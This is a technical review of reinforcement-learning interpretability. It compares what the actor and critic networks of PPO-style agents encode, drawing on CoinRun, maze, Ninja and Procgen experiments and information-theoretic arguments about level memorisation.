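Langosco and colleagues compared the actor's and critic's outputs directly when they moved the coin in CoinRun. According to the paper's appendix, the actor and critic were feedforward networks on top of a shared trunk, a residual convolutional network based on IMPALA's but without its memory. In the maze agents from the same project, the actor and critic heads are each a single linear layer.

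Langosco and colleagues first recorded the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the value's sensitivity to each pixel highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. But the signs of the sensitivities were hard to interpret, and the researchers acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat.

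Then they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. In a typical episode, the value peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent kept moving right as the value fell. If the actor had been pursuing what its critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. From this, they concluded that the actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

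In training, the critic's stand-in for the coin (the end wall) never conflicted with the actor's (moving right). An agent touching the wall was about to collect the coin, so a high value there was accurate, and pressing right led to the coin. Nothing lay beyond the wall, so neither head had learned what to output there. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, meaning that the actor and critic tend towards different solutions when several fit the training data. The critic also learns from a different signal, returns, which are high near the wall, while the actor learns from advantages, which only compare actions.

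A shared trunk allows this because the two heads can use the same features differently. The experiment tested only whether the actor would stop at the wall, so the actor may well have used the wall for something else, such as judging a jump. The result is therefore consistent with the second claim, that the actor encodes what the critic encodes, but counts against inferring the fourth, that the actor pursues what the critic values.

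### Which frames to use for attribution

When the group that ran the coin experiments put the 2020 agent into levels with moved coins, it ignored the coin, as their own agents had, unless it happened to bump into it. Yet the agent had a clear coin feature that raised its value output, which would naturally have suggested that it was pursuing the coin.

The group also applied the 2020 attribution method to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and the factorisation no longer produced a feature for coins alone. Several features included coins, some of them mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. These results do not by themselves establish that the coin had stopped mattering to the critic.

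Jacob Hilton, the lead researcher on the 2020 work, pointed out that this analysis had used the altered levels twice, first to choose the important directions and then to measure attribution along them. The original coin direction might still have affected the value, but too little for the factorisation to select it. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring them on the altered ones. If the coin direction did lose attribution, the early layers might be responding less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might be giving that response less weight. He expected a mixture of the two.

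He also noted that the levels were more unfamiliar to the network than the group had realised. The group had built them from the Procgen version of CoinRun, which lacks the grey squares that show speed, but the network had been trained on the original version. Finally, he warned that the labels could mislead. A feature that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in most of its strongest examples, because those examples are selected for being extreme.

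The comparison on 950 images changes what is in the picture and measures the critic's output, so it doesn't require choosing directions. But it can't show whether the trunk had stopped representing the coin or the coin had only stopped affecting the value. In the second case, the actor might still receive a coin feature that the critic no longer used.

### Steering the maze agents

The strongest evidence about which trunk features control a policy comes from a maze game. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco's group had trained to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

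Whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. Even after they accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, the agent was more likely to go for it when the straight-line distance was short.

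A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. By eye, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test them, they ran the network on one maze and replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when its cheese was somewhere else. The policy therefore used these channels mostly for the location of the cheese, though the 11% shows that they also carried other information.

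They could also direct the agent by editing its activations. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to a target square. On 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese, just as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

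Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without the cheese present. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. A researcher who had tried only the ineffective direction might have concluded that the policy didn't use the feature.

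These edits act upstream of both heads, so they would normally change the value as well as the policy, but the main experiments measured only the agent's behavior. The experiments are more direct evidence that the policy uses the 11 channels than anything from CoinRun, but they don't show whether someone starting from the critic would have found the same channels.

The meaning of a channel can also change when the cheese moves. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines channel 121, whose total activation is high when the agent needs to go up to reach the cheese. When the cheese was in its training region, a total above 30 meant the agent almost certainly needed to go up, but the same reading was less reliable when the cheese was elsewhere. The analysis does not involve the value output.

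A later project looked at Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order before it reaches a gem. The researchers used a five-layer network modelled on the 2020 CoinRun agent. They found that the same channels were active for every object, at different strengths, with no separate channels for the different keys. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time.

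Strongly negative activations in this network marked places the agent still had to visit. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the objects. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. This is better evidence than the edits to individual channels, most of which needed values far outside the normal range.

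Progress through a level also helps predict future reward, so the Heist channels are a good place to look for a feature that both heads use. The published measurements cover which object the agent collected and where it went, but not the value head.

### Recent work usually reads one output

Studies of trained game agents in 2025 and 2026 have mostly continued to examine either the policy or the critic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs from a set of 24. In 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived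 the second. Brown and Young describe these scores as what agents "value", but the scores come entirely from behaviour, not from a critic. They would still make a good test for a critic, because one whose output ranked the objects in a different order would be a poor guide to what the agent goes after.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) trained PPO agents with two versions of the IMPALA-CNN on 200 levels per game. It examines the rule for choosing actions and the randomness left in the policy, both of which concern the actor's output. Training did not normalise or clip the rewards, so the critic's influence on the trunk probably varied from game to game with the size of the returns.

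Two studies of chess networks give some idea of how the outputs could be compared. *TDHook* (2025), which introduces a software framework for interpretability, takes a network whose policy and value outputs share a backbone and computes two attribution maps for the same board, one for the logit of the best legal move and one for the estimated probability of winning. Such maps can show whether the two outputs are sensitive to the same squares, but showing that they use the same features would require editing the shared layers. Researchers studying the chess engine Leela Chess Zero focused on the policy but found that their results also held for the value output, which they thought was probably because the two share a body. So the two heads do not always disagree as they did in CoinRun.

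Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) report the most detailed recent study of a critic in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. After training the agent for 10 billion steps, they altered one part of an observation at a time and recorded how the critic's output changed.

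Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect a diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. If the critic had only learned to associate diamonds with reward, it would not be expected to distinguish diamonds the agent could collect from those it couldn't. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. The critic also rated a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

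The critic had also learned a cruder rule, giving lower values to states with fuller inventories. Items in the inventory usually mean that the agent has already collected many of the rewards. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states from the same episode, the late inventory lowered the value in both settings in 89.1% of episodes. The critic can therefore give a state a lower value when the agent has more tools, even though the tools are useful.

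These experiments are strong evidence for the first of the four claims, that the critic encodes the feature. The evidence about the actor is indirect. The diamond states come from episodes in which the agent went on to collect the diamond, so its behaviour fitted the rule there, but Naderi and colleagues did not intervene on the policy's features. A first check would be to run the policy on their altered observations. If removing the pickaxe also makes the agent less likely to try to mine the diamond, the policy responds to the same condition as the critic.

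Naderi and colleagues did find one link with behaviour. In 69% of episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. This costs no reward, whereas a slow death from hunger or thirst does. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's output was negative in 72% of cases, and food, water or energy was at two or below in 99%. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour. Naderi and colleagues infer that the agent had recognised that its health was about to decline. The negative values fit this account, but they can't have sent the agent into the lava. The same rewards had trained both the actor and the critic, and the penalty changed what both learned. The critic's output was also close to zero for most of the later part of an episode, so slightly negative readings may have been common even far from lava. In the other 28% of cases, the reading before the agent entered the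 lava wasn't negative.

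## Why might acting and predicting value need different features?

Even a perfect actor and a perfect critic may need different information about the same frame, because one chooses an action and the other predicts reward. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) call this the policy-value representation asymmetry in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that estimating value accurately takes more information than choosing the right action, and that a shared trunk therefore learns features that make the policy worse on new levels.

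### Two levels of Ninja

One example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, which is always to the character's right. Two levels start with the character, bombs and platform in matching positions. Only the colours differ, with a black background in the first level and a blue one in the second. The best action in both is to move right. The levels then diverge, and a PPO agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50.

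Raileanu and Fergus used a discount factor of 0.999, so the starting values are

10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

A critic that can't tell the levels apart does best by predicting 9.64 for both, which is off by about 0.13 each time. A critic can predict both values correctly if it associates the black background with the higher value and the blue one with the lower. The background has no effect on the game, so this association doesn't help on a new level, and it doesn't help the policy, which should move right in either case.

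An error of 0.13 is small, but other differences between levels are larger. A level that takes 500 steps has a starting value of only 6.1. Failures matter even more, and the PPO agents' average of 7.3 on Ninja's training levels means they failed in about 27% of episodes. If the failures happen mostly on particular levels, the values there are close to zero, and a critic that recognises those levels can avoid very large errors. The incentive to recognise levels where the agent fails disappears as the policy approaches perfection, but the differences in length remain.

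### Signs that critics memorise levels

The opening frame of a Ninja level doesn't show where the level ends. A critic that had learned only general features should therefore predict similar values for opening frames that differ only in colour. Raileanu and Fergus measured how much PPO's value predictions varied across the opening frames of 200 training levels in Ninja, Climber and Jumper. The predictions generally varied less for agents trained on more levels, which suggests that critics trained on few levels had memorised them. They chose these three games because the effect was clearest there.

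They also plotted the predicted value over single episodes. If an agent is certain to reach the goal, the true value rises almost linearly, by about 0.01 per step. On their example levels, the value predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose in much the same way, while the value predicted by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. The first agent's critic had apparently learned how many steps were left, like the critic of the CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels.

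A third result is harder to interpret. In most Procgen games, PPO agents trained on more levels had both a higher value loss and a higher score on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus take this as support for their claim that fitting the value closely harms a policy that shares a trunk with the critic. But the number of training levels could explain both trends. More levels are harder to memorise, which raises the critic's error, and also give the policy more varied experience, which raises its score. So the correlation could appear even if the value features didn't harm the policy.

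### The smallest features that suffice

Garcin and colleagues turn the argument into a definition. A representation is optimal for a given loss if it meets two conditions:

1. With the best possible head on top, it reaches the lowest loss that any representation and head could reach.
2. Among the representations that meet the first condition, it has the fewest distinct outputs.

The second condition removes everything the head does not need. Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. At each step it sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part to be inspected, and it accepts or rejects that part. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part, and otherwise ends after the last part. Levels differ in their specifications and in the number and order of parts.

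Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and there is no discounting:

| Parts left, including this one | This part | Optimal value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | 3 | Accept |
| 3 | Defective | 3 | Reject |
| 1 | Good | 1 | Accept |
| 1 | Defective | 1 | Reject |

The actor's optimal representation has two states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The critic's has one state for each possible value (here, one for each number of parts left). The critic's states follow a predictable sequence (3, 2, 1), while the actor's current state gives no information about its next one.

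An actor that received only the critic's states could not tell good parts from defective ones. Garcin and colleagues say that its best response would be to reject everything, which prevents an early end. But that depends on how many parts there are and how likely each is to be defective. With three parts, each with a 10% chance of being defective, rejecting everything earns 0.3 on average and accepting everything earns 2.44. Both fall short of the 3 that an optimal policy earns.

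This goes further than the Ninja example, because the critic's minimal features also lack something the actor needs. The actor can even need more states than the critic. On an endless line with a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal value is 10 in every state, so the critic needs only one state, while the actor still needs two.

The example depends on the critic estimating only the value of a state. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) distinguish two standards for a representation. It is π*-sufficient if it merges two states only when the optimal policy is the same in both, and Q*-sufficient if it merges them only when every action has the same optimal value in both. The second standard implies the first, but not the reverse. A critic that estimates the value of each action must therefore separate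 good parts from defective ones, and it must also keep the number of parts left, which the policy doesn't need.

Predicting value can be much harder than choosing the best action. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision problems in which a small, shallow circuit can compute the optimal action, but computing the optimal action values is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. It also constructs problems in which both tasks are NP-complete, so a complicated value function does not always come with a simple policy.

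Simple policies are common in problems with a regular structure. A shop's best rule may be to reorder when stock falls below 20, even though its expected profit changes with every item on the shelf. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) points out that the boundaries where the best action changes are enough to reconstruct such a policy, and that a full value function may hold much more information than the policy needs. The theory describes policies that are already optimal, so it doesn't predict which features a network will learn during training.

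### A bound on the cost of recognising levels

Garcin and colleagues use the mutual information I(Z_A; L) between the actor's features Z_A and the level L to connect surplus features with poor generalisation. It is zero if the features give no information about which level the agent is in, and ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, if they always identify one of 200 equally likely levels. One nat is enough to narrow 200 levels down to about 74.

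*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) estimates this quantity for a shared trunk using a classifier that predicts the level from the trunk's features. With 200 equally likely levels, an estimate of one nat means the classifier gives the correct level a geometric mean probability of about 1.4%, compared with 0.5% for a blind guess.

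Garcin and colleagues then state that the average return on the training levels exceeds the average return on all levels by at most

√( 2D² / |L| × I(Z_A; L) )

where |L| is the number of training levels and every value lies between −D/2 and D/2. If values stay within 10 of zero, D is 20. With 200 levels and one nat, the bound is √(2 × 400/200 × 1), or 2 points of return. With full identification it rises to 4.6 points, and with no level information it is zero. For comparison, PPO's scores on Ninja in the experiments by Raileanu and Fergus were 7.3 on training levels and 5.9 on the full range of levels, a gap of 1.4.

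The bound rests on a lemma from *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020). The lemma uses the information the policy carries about the levels. The policy head receives only Z_A, so Garcin and colleagues reason that the policy can't carry more of this information than Z_A does.

The mutual information in the lemma is between the whole set of training levels and the policy that training produces. It is high if a different set of 200 levels would have led to a recognisably different policy. Predicting the level from the features on one frame measures something else, because a feature for background colour could identify many levels and still emerge from training on almost any set. A measured value of one nat therefore doesn't strictly guarantee a gap below 2 points, but it does show that the policy has access to information it could use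 to memorise levels.

Some level information is also harmless. Garcin and colleagues prove that features carry level information whenever some feature state is more common in one level than overall. Suppose two assembly-line levels are equally common, with 10% defective parts in the first and 50% in the second. The actor's two states then carry about 0.1 nats about the level because "reject" comes up more often in the second, but the policy is still correct in both.

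### Why value information can bring level information with it

The next step in the argument is an identity:

I(Z; L) = [ I(Z; V) − I(Z; V | L) ] + I(Z; L | V)

I(Z; V) is the information the features carry about value, and I(Z; V | L) is the information they add about value once the level is known. The difference in the brackets is the level-specific part of the value information. The last term is information about the level that is unrelated to value.

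In the Ninja example, if we consider only the two opening frames, a feature that records whether the background is black or blue determines the value, so I(Z; V) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Within either level the starting value is fixed, so I(Z; V | L) is zero. All 0.69 nats are therefore level-specific, and the feature identifies the level completely. On an assembly line where every level had the same number of parts, a feature that counted the parts left would also predict the value perfectly, but it would carry no information about the level.

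Garcin and colleagues conclude that I(Z; L) increases with the level-specific part. This holds if the last term stays the same, which training doesn't guarantee. Suppose there are four levels, one for each combination of short or long and black or blue. If a feature changes from recording colour to recording length, the level-specific value information rises from zero to 0.69 nats, but I(Z; L) stays at 0.69 nats because the colour information is lost. Training a trunk to predict value can therefore add level information, but it may also replace what was already there.

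### Why trained agents may differ

The assembly-line argument depends heavily on requiring the fewest possible states. A trunk with six states, one for each combination of three part counts and two conditions, would be larger than either head needs but would let both perform perfectly. Garcin and colleagues argue that a shared trunk of limited capacity may have no room for both kinds of information, but this is a concern only if the trunk is nearly full. Gradient descent also doesn't delete every feature a head could do without, and the separate actors that Garcin and colleagues trained kept much of the value information.

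The features a policy needs also depend on which levels it must play. Background colour is useless to a policy that must work on every possible Ninja level, but it can help one that will only play 200 of them. Bertran and colleagues prove that, on a finite set of levels, a policy that identifies the level can do better than one that uses only features that generalise. For example, it can take a running jump because it has learned that there is no hazard at the landing point in that level.

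Their CoinRun results fit this. An agent trained on 500 levels scored 9.74 on those levels, compared with 9.14 for an agent trained on unlimited levels. When the agents succeeded, the 500-level agent also reached the coin about 4.7 steps sooner on average, in episodes of 45 to 50 steps, although the difference varied widely between levels. On new levels, it scored only 7.47, compared with 9.05 for the other agent. Because the policy and value heads shared a trunk, the critic's loss may have supplied some of the level-specific features. But the policy's own loss also favored learning them, and would still do so without the critic's gradient.

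Value features can also help an actor learn, even if the finished policy could do without them. The policy gradient is noisy, and it gives little guidance until the agent tries actions with clearly different results. The value loss gives the shared trunk a target on every frame, and features for bombs or goals that improve the value forecast are often useful for choosing actions too. Raileanu and Fergus therefore separate the networks but also train the policy network to predict advantages. They cite the finding by Cobbe and colleagues that PPO with separate networks made no progress on many Procgen games. Garcin and colleagues later got better scores from separate PPO networks than from a shared trunk, so the value gradient isn't always necessary.

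Theory gives another reason not to aim for the smallest possible features. Rakelly and colleagues cite a proof that an agent may fail to learn the optimal policy from features that are sufficient to represent it. Q*-sufficient features do guarantee that Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, converges to the optimal policy. The guarantee doesn't cover PPO, but together these results show that an agent may need information during learning that its final policy doesn't use.

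How much the critic gains from memorising also depends on what the agent can see. If the whole assembly line is in view, the critic can count the parts left. The actor doesn't need the count, but counting also works on new levels, so the extra feature is much less likely to cause overfitting. Raileanu and Fergus expect their method to help most in partially observed games with a goal to reach and episodes of varying length.

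Training on more varied levels has a similar effect. Bertran and colleagues show that, averaged over possible sets of levels, the dynamics an agent experiences match those of the whole game. With very many levels, memorising each one becomes impractical, and the critic does best to give ambiguous opening frames the same average value. It doesn't need a feature for the background to do this.

### What a perfect critic would show about a perfect actor

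Suppose a researcher examines the critic of an optimal assembly-line agent whose actor and critic each have their minimal representation. The critic has a feature for the number of parts left. This feature is accurate on new levels, and changing it changes the predicted value, but the actor has no such feature. The agent's actions depend only on whether the current part is defective, which the critic does not represent. More training would not remove this difference, because neither network is flawed.

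In a shared trunk, the same researcher would find both features, but only the one for defects would affect the actions. This asymmetry can lead training to use some of the trunk's capacity for features that only help predict value.

Some of the critic's features are less reliable evidence about the actor than others. The number of steps left, which level is being played and the rewards already collected can change the predicted value without changing the best next action, whereas a nearby hazard usually changes both.

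## What do the two networks encode once they are separated?

The assembly-line agent is an idealisation, so only measurement can show how much a real actor and critic differ in what they encode when they stop sharing a trunk. Garcin and colleagues found that the separate critic encodes more about which level the agent is in and how one frame leads to the next, while the separate actor encodes more about the agent's actions. Both encode more about value than a shared trunk does, even though the separate actor isn't trained with a value loss.

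Garcin and colleagues trained PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG), and DCPG, a close relative of PPG that trains its critic on delayed targets. They trained each algorithm both with a shared trunk and with separate networks. On each Procgen game, the agents learned from 200 easy levels over 25 million steps. The researchers also trained agents on four continuous-control tasks in which a distracting video plays over the image of a simulated body, and they tested them with different videos from those used in training. They list shared-trunk settings only for Procgen, so the comparison of shared and separate networks comes from those games.

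### Four kinds of information

After training, Garcin and colleagues ran each agent on its training levels, sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated four kinds of mutual information:

1. Level identity: how much the features reveal about which training level the frame came from.
2. Value: how much they reveal about the discounted return from that frame to the end of the episode.
3. Action taken: how much the features of two consecutive frames, taken together, reveal about the action between them.
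4. Link between consecutive states: how much the features of one frame help to pick out the next frame's features from those of unrelated frames.

The value measure uses the returns the agent collected rather than the critic's output, so it works equally well for an actor with no value head.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Garcin and colleagues used a method based on nearest neighbours. For level identity, the method starts from one frame and finds the third-closest frame from the same level, by straight-line distance between features. It then counts the frames from any level within that distance. If there are m of them, and the level supplies n of the 4,096 sampled frames, the starting frame contributes roughly

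ln( (3/m) / (n/4096) )

This compares the level's share of the neighbourhood with its share of the whole sample. With 200 equally common levels, n is about 20. If the neighbourhood contains only frames from the same level, m is 3 and the contribution is 5.3 nats, which is enough to identify the level. If m is 60, the contribution is 2.3 nats, and if m is 600, it is zero. The estimate averages these contributions over all frames. A related method handles returns, which are continuous and have no labels to match.

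Distance becomes a poor measure of similarity when there are many dimensions. A Procgen frame consists of 12,288 numbers. A saw changes few of them and a new background changes thousands, so two frames can be close even when one is far more dangerous. The method therefore tends to miss value information in raw frames and picks up level information more easily. Garcin and colleagues ran into this problem when their estimate sometimes came out higher for the network's features than for the frame, even though the features are computed from the frame and can't contain more information than it does.

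The estimate also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying one feature by 100 leaves the true mutual information unchanged, but that feature then determines which frames count as neighbours. Garcin and colleagues report that their measurements barely changed with other numbers of neighbours and other definitions of distance. This makes the comparisons between networks more credible, but the absolute amounts of information remain doubtful. Like a probe, the method can't show whether the policy uses what the features encode.

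### How the actor and critic changed

For PPO on Procgen, the features of the separate networks differed from those of the shared trunk as follows:

| Information | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken | +23% | −48% |
| Link between consecutive states | −96% | +324% |

Both columns start from the same trunk, so dividing one by the other gives a rough comparison of the two networks.

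The critic has about 1.7 times as much level information as the actor, so someone who reads only the critic will tend to overestimate how much the policy has memorised. A critic feature that seems to represent an object is also more likely than a similar feature in a shared trunk to be a marker for particular levels. But the actor has many such markers too. By the same estimator, it extracted 52% of the level information available in its frames, compared with 65% for the shared trunk and 88% for the critic. The gap was much narrower in PPG, where the actor also learns from value targets, with 76% for the actor and 82% for the critic.

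Liu and colleagues found a similar split when they supplied each environment's identity directly, as a label. Giving the label to the critic helped, but when the actor received it too, return collapsed in both training and testing. The critic still needed features that hold across environments. Training a separate value network for each environment made learning much slower than training a single critic that received the labels.

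The value result is the most encouraging for someone reading a critic, because the actor has nearly as much information about value as the critic. But it only measures how much information each network has. The critic's features could predict returns from the background while the actor's predict them equally well from nearby hazards, so the actor still needs its own probe.

By contrast, the critic holds less than half as much information about actions as the actor does. In CoinRun, this information could include details of the character's movement that reveal whether it has just jumped. A researcher who doesn't find such a feature in the critic has learned very little about whether the actor has it.

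The two networks differ most in how much information they encode about the link between consecutive states, as the assembly-line example suggested. The critic has about a hundred times as much of this information as the actor, though the exact ratio is unreliable because the actor's estimate is close to zero. A value curve that rises smoothly through an episode may therefore come from features in the critic that track progress and have no counterpart in the actor. The measure also partly reflects level identity, because consecutive frames always come from the same level.

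Neither network has a complete model of the game, meaning one in which its current features and the action are enough to predict its next features. The actor lacks much of the information about what comes next, and the critic lacks much of the information about actions. Garcin and colleagues measured both kinds of information and found no significant correlation between their sum and an agent's score.

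The amount of training also changed when the networks were separated. The shared network made three passes over each batch of experience, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine. More passes give a network more opportunity to memorise its levels, so some of the critic's extra level information, and some of the actor's reduction, may come from the amount of training. Garcin and colleagues report the same kind of specialisation on the continuous-control tasks, where both networks made a single pass. The number of passes is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between actor and critic, but it could well affect the percentages in the table.

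### Networks that update like lookup tables

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured memorisation differently. They updated a network on one recorded step, noted how its output changed on every step, and repeated this for each step to build a matrix with one row per update. The update rank is the number of independent rows, ignoring negligible ones. A high rank suggests that the network treats each state separately. In a lookup table with one entry per state, each update changes only that state's entry, so all the rows are independent. If the network had a single weight, every row would be a multiple of every other.

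One experiment compared a shared-trunk PPO agent with DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus's method, in which the actor and critic share no parameters. Each agent trained on 10 levels of a Procgen game. In every game, DAAC's critic had a much higher update rank than the other networks, at least early in training. Removing the critic's gradient also gave the actor a much lower rank early on in several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner. Later in training, the actors' ranks sometimes exceeded that of DAAC's critic. Ten levels are easy to memorise, so the early difference might be smaller with Procgen's usual 200.

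Their explanation concerns critics that learn partly from their own estimates. Suppose the critic is a lookup table and its error is a sum of components. Each component has a number κ that describes how it changes as the agent moves. An error that is the same everywhere has κ = 1, and one that flips its sign at every step has κ = −1. Under temporal-difference learning, the size of a component after training time t is proportional to

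exp(−t(1 − γκ))

With γ = 0.999, the constant error shrinks at a rate of 0.001 and the flipping error at 1.999, about 2,000 times as fast. The critic therefore fits abrupt differences between neighbouring states long before it gets the broad structure right, and a neural network that starts this way may learn features that don't carry over to other states. If the targets were observed returns, every component would shrink at the same rate. Critics trained on GAE targets fall in between, with a ratio of about 50 when λ = 0.95.

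Lyle and colleagues then copied trained PPO policies into new networks. They trained these networks only to reproduce the policy's action probabilities on frames the original agent had collected, with no value loss. The gap between training and test scores was no larger than the original's, and test scores improved significantly in several games, including BigFish and Climber. A network can therefore represent a finished policy without learning to predict value, even if the original agent needed value features to find that policy. Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the missing value gradient and partly to the targets being fixed, rather than coming from a policy that keeps changing as it learns.

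### How a separate critic still affects the actor

The 37% rise in the actor's value information needs an explanation, because a separate PPO critic can affect the actor only through advantage estimates.

The critic's estimates can still change what the agent sees. In the earlier coin example, the first action had an estimated advantage of 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 at λ = 0. If the critic overrates the second state at 9 instead of 8, the advantage becomes 2.1. The update then raises the action's probability more, so the agent visits the overrated state more often. Both networks learn from the frames it collects there.

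Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic may lead the policy to collect frames that contain more value information, so the actor picks up more of it without becoming better at extracting it. Or the advantage estimates may train the actor to extract the same information as the critic, effectively transferring features from one network to the other. To distinguish between these explanations, they divided the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the frames.

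Garcin and colleagues conclude that data collection explains the rise in the actor's value information, at least in PPO. A transfer of features would raise the share of the available value information that the actor extracts, but the shared trunk extracted 89.3% and the separate actor 90.1%, with standard errors of 2 and 4 percentage points. The frames that the separate agent collected contained more value information, so its actor could extract more without extracting a larger share. As a hypothetical example, if one agent's frames contain 1 nat of value information and its actor extracts 0.9, while another agent's frames contain 1.37 nats and its actor extracts 1.23, the second actor has 37% more value information, but both actors extract about 90% of what is available.

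They also added losses to the critic and left the actor's loss alone. One of these was MICo, which arranges features so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. In most cases, the agent then collected frames with more value information. For PPO on Procgen, the added losses also made the agent play worse. The lower scores help rule out another explanation, that frames contain more value information simply because a better agent reaches more varied parts of each level.

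The evidence against a transfer of features is weaker than the evidence for an effect on data collection. The estimate of information is sometimes higher for the features than for the frame, so Garcin and colleagues capped each share at 100%. An average near 90% leaves little room for an increase, and some games may have reached the cap under both designs. The result for level information, which is further from the cap, is less clear. Adding MICo to the critic raised the actor's share of level information from 52% to 60%, with standard errors of about 3 points, although the amount available in the frames did not change significantly. Advantage estimates that differ between levels could have trained the actor to tell the levels apart. Measuring both actors on the same frames would be a cleaner test, because any difference would have to come from the networks.

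The actor also influences the critic, because the critic trains on the data the actor collects. When Garcin and colleagues added MICo to the actor alone, the critic encoded 64% of the available information about actions, down from 86%.

The same feature can therefore appear in both networks without having been transferred from one to the other. For example, a critic that overestimates the value of places with coins could lead the agent to visit them more often. Both networks would then train on more observations of coins, so the critic would affect the actor's features without transferring its own.

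### A dispute over performance

Garcin and colleagues found that PPO scored higher with separate networks than with a shared one, both on the training levels and on new ones. They also compared networks of different sizes, up to 4.8 million parameters, because two networks have about twice as many parameters as one of the same design. The separate networks still did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters. This counts against the idea that a shared trunk does worse only because it is too small to hold both kinds of features. A larger trunk should have helped with that, but it would not remove interference between the two losses.

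This conflicts with the earlier finding by Cobbe and colleagues that sharing is critical on Procgen. The two experiments used the same benchmark and the same algorithm, but they differed in several ways:

| Setting | Cobbe and colleagues | Garcin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 100 million | 25 million |
| Games running in parallel | 256 | 64 |
| Frames in each batch | 65,536 | 16,384 |
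| Number of batches | about 1,526 | about 1,526 |
| Passes, shared network | 3 | 3 |
| Passes, separate networks | not stated | actor 1, critic 9 |

The number of passes is the most promising explanation, since Cobbe and colleagues' results suggest that the critic, rather than the actor, needs the extra passes. If they kept three passes for both separate networks, their critic made a third as many as Garcin and colleagues' critic did, and it had to learn its features without the policy's gradient. Their actor would also have made more passes than their later experiments favoured. But three passes were enough for the shared network, so the number of passes may not explain such a large failure. Cobbe and colleagues also thought that on Procgen, features learned by predicting value helped the policy more than an accurate critic did.

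The choice of levels may have mattered too. Garcin and colleagues used 200 training levels, few enough for a critic to memorise. As Raileanu and Fergus point out, Cobbe and colleagues evaluated PPG only on the distribution of levels it trained on, because they wanted it to learn from less experience. If those levels were too varied to memorise, value features were more likely to help the actor, which would favour sharing. But this difference doesn't explain why, in the other experiment, separate networks also scored better on the training levels, where memorising a level shouldn't hurt.

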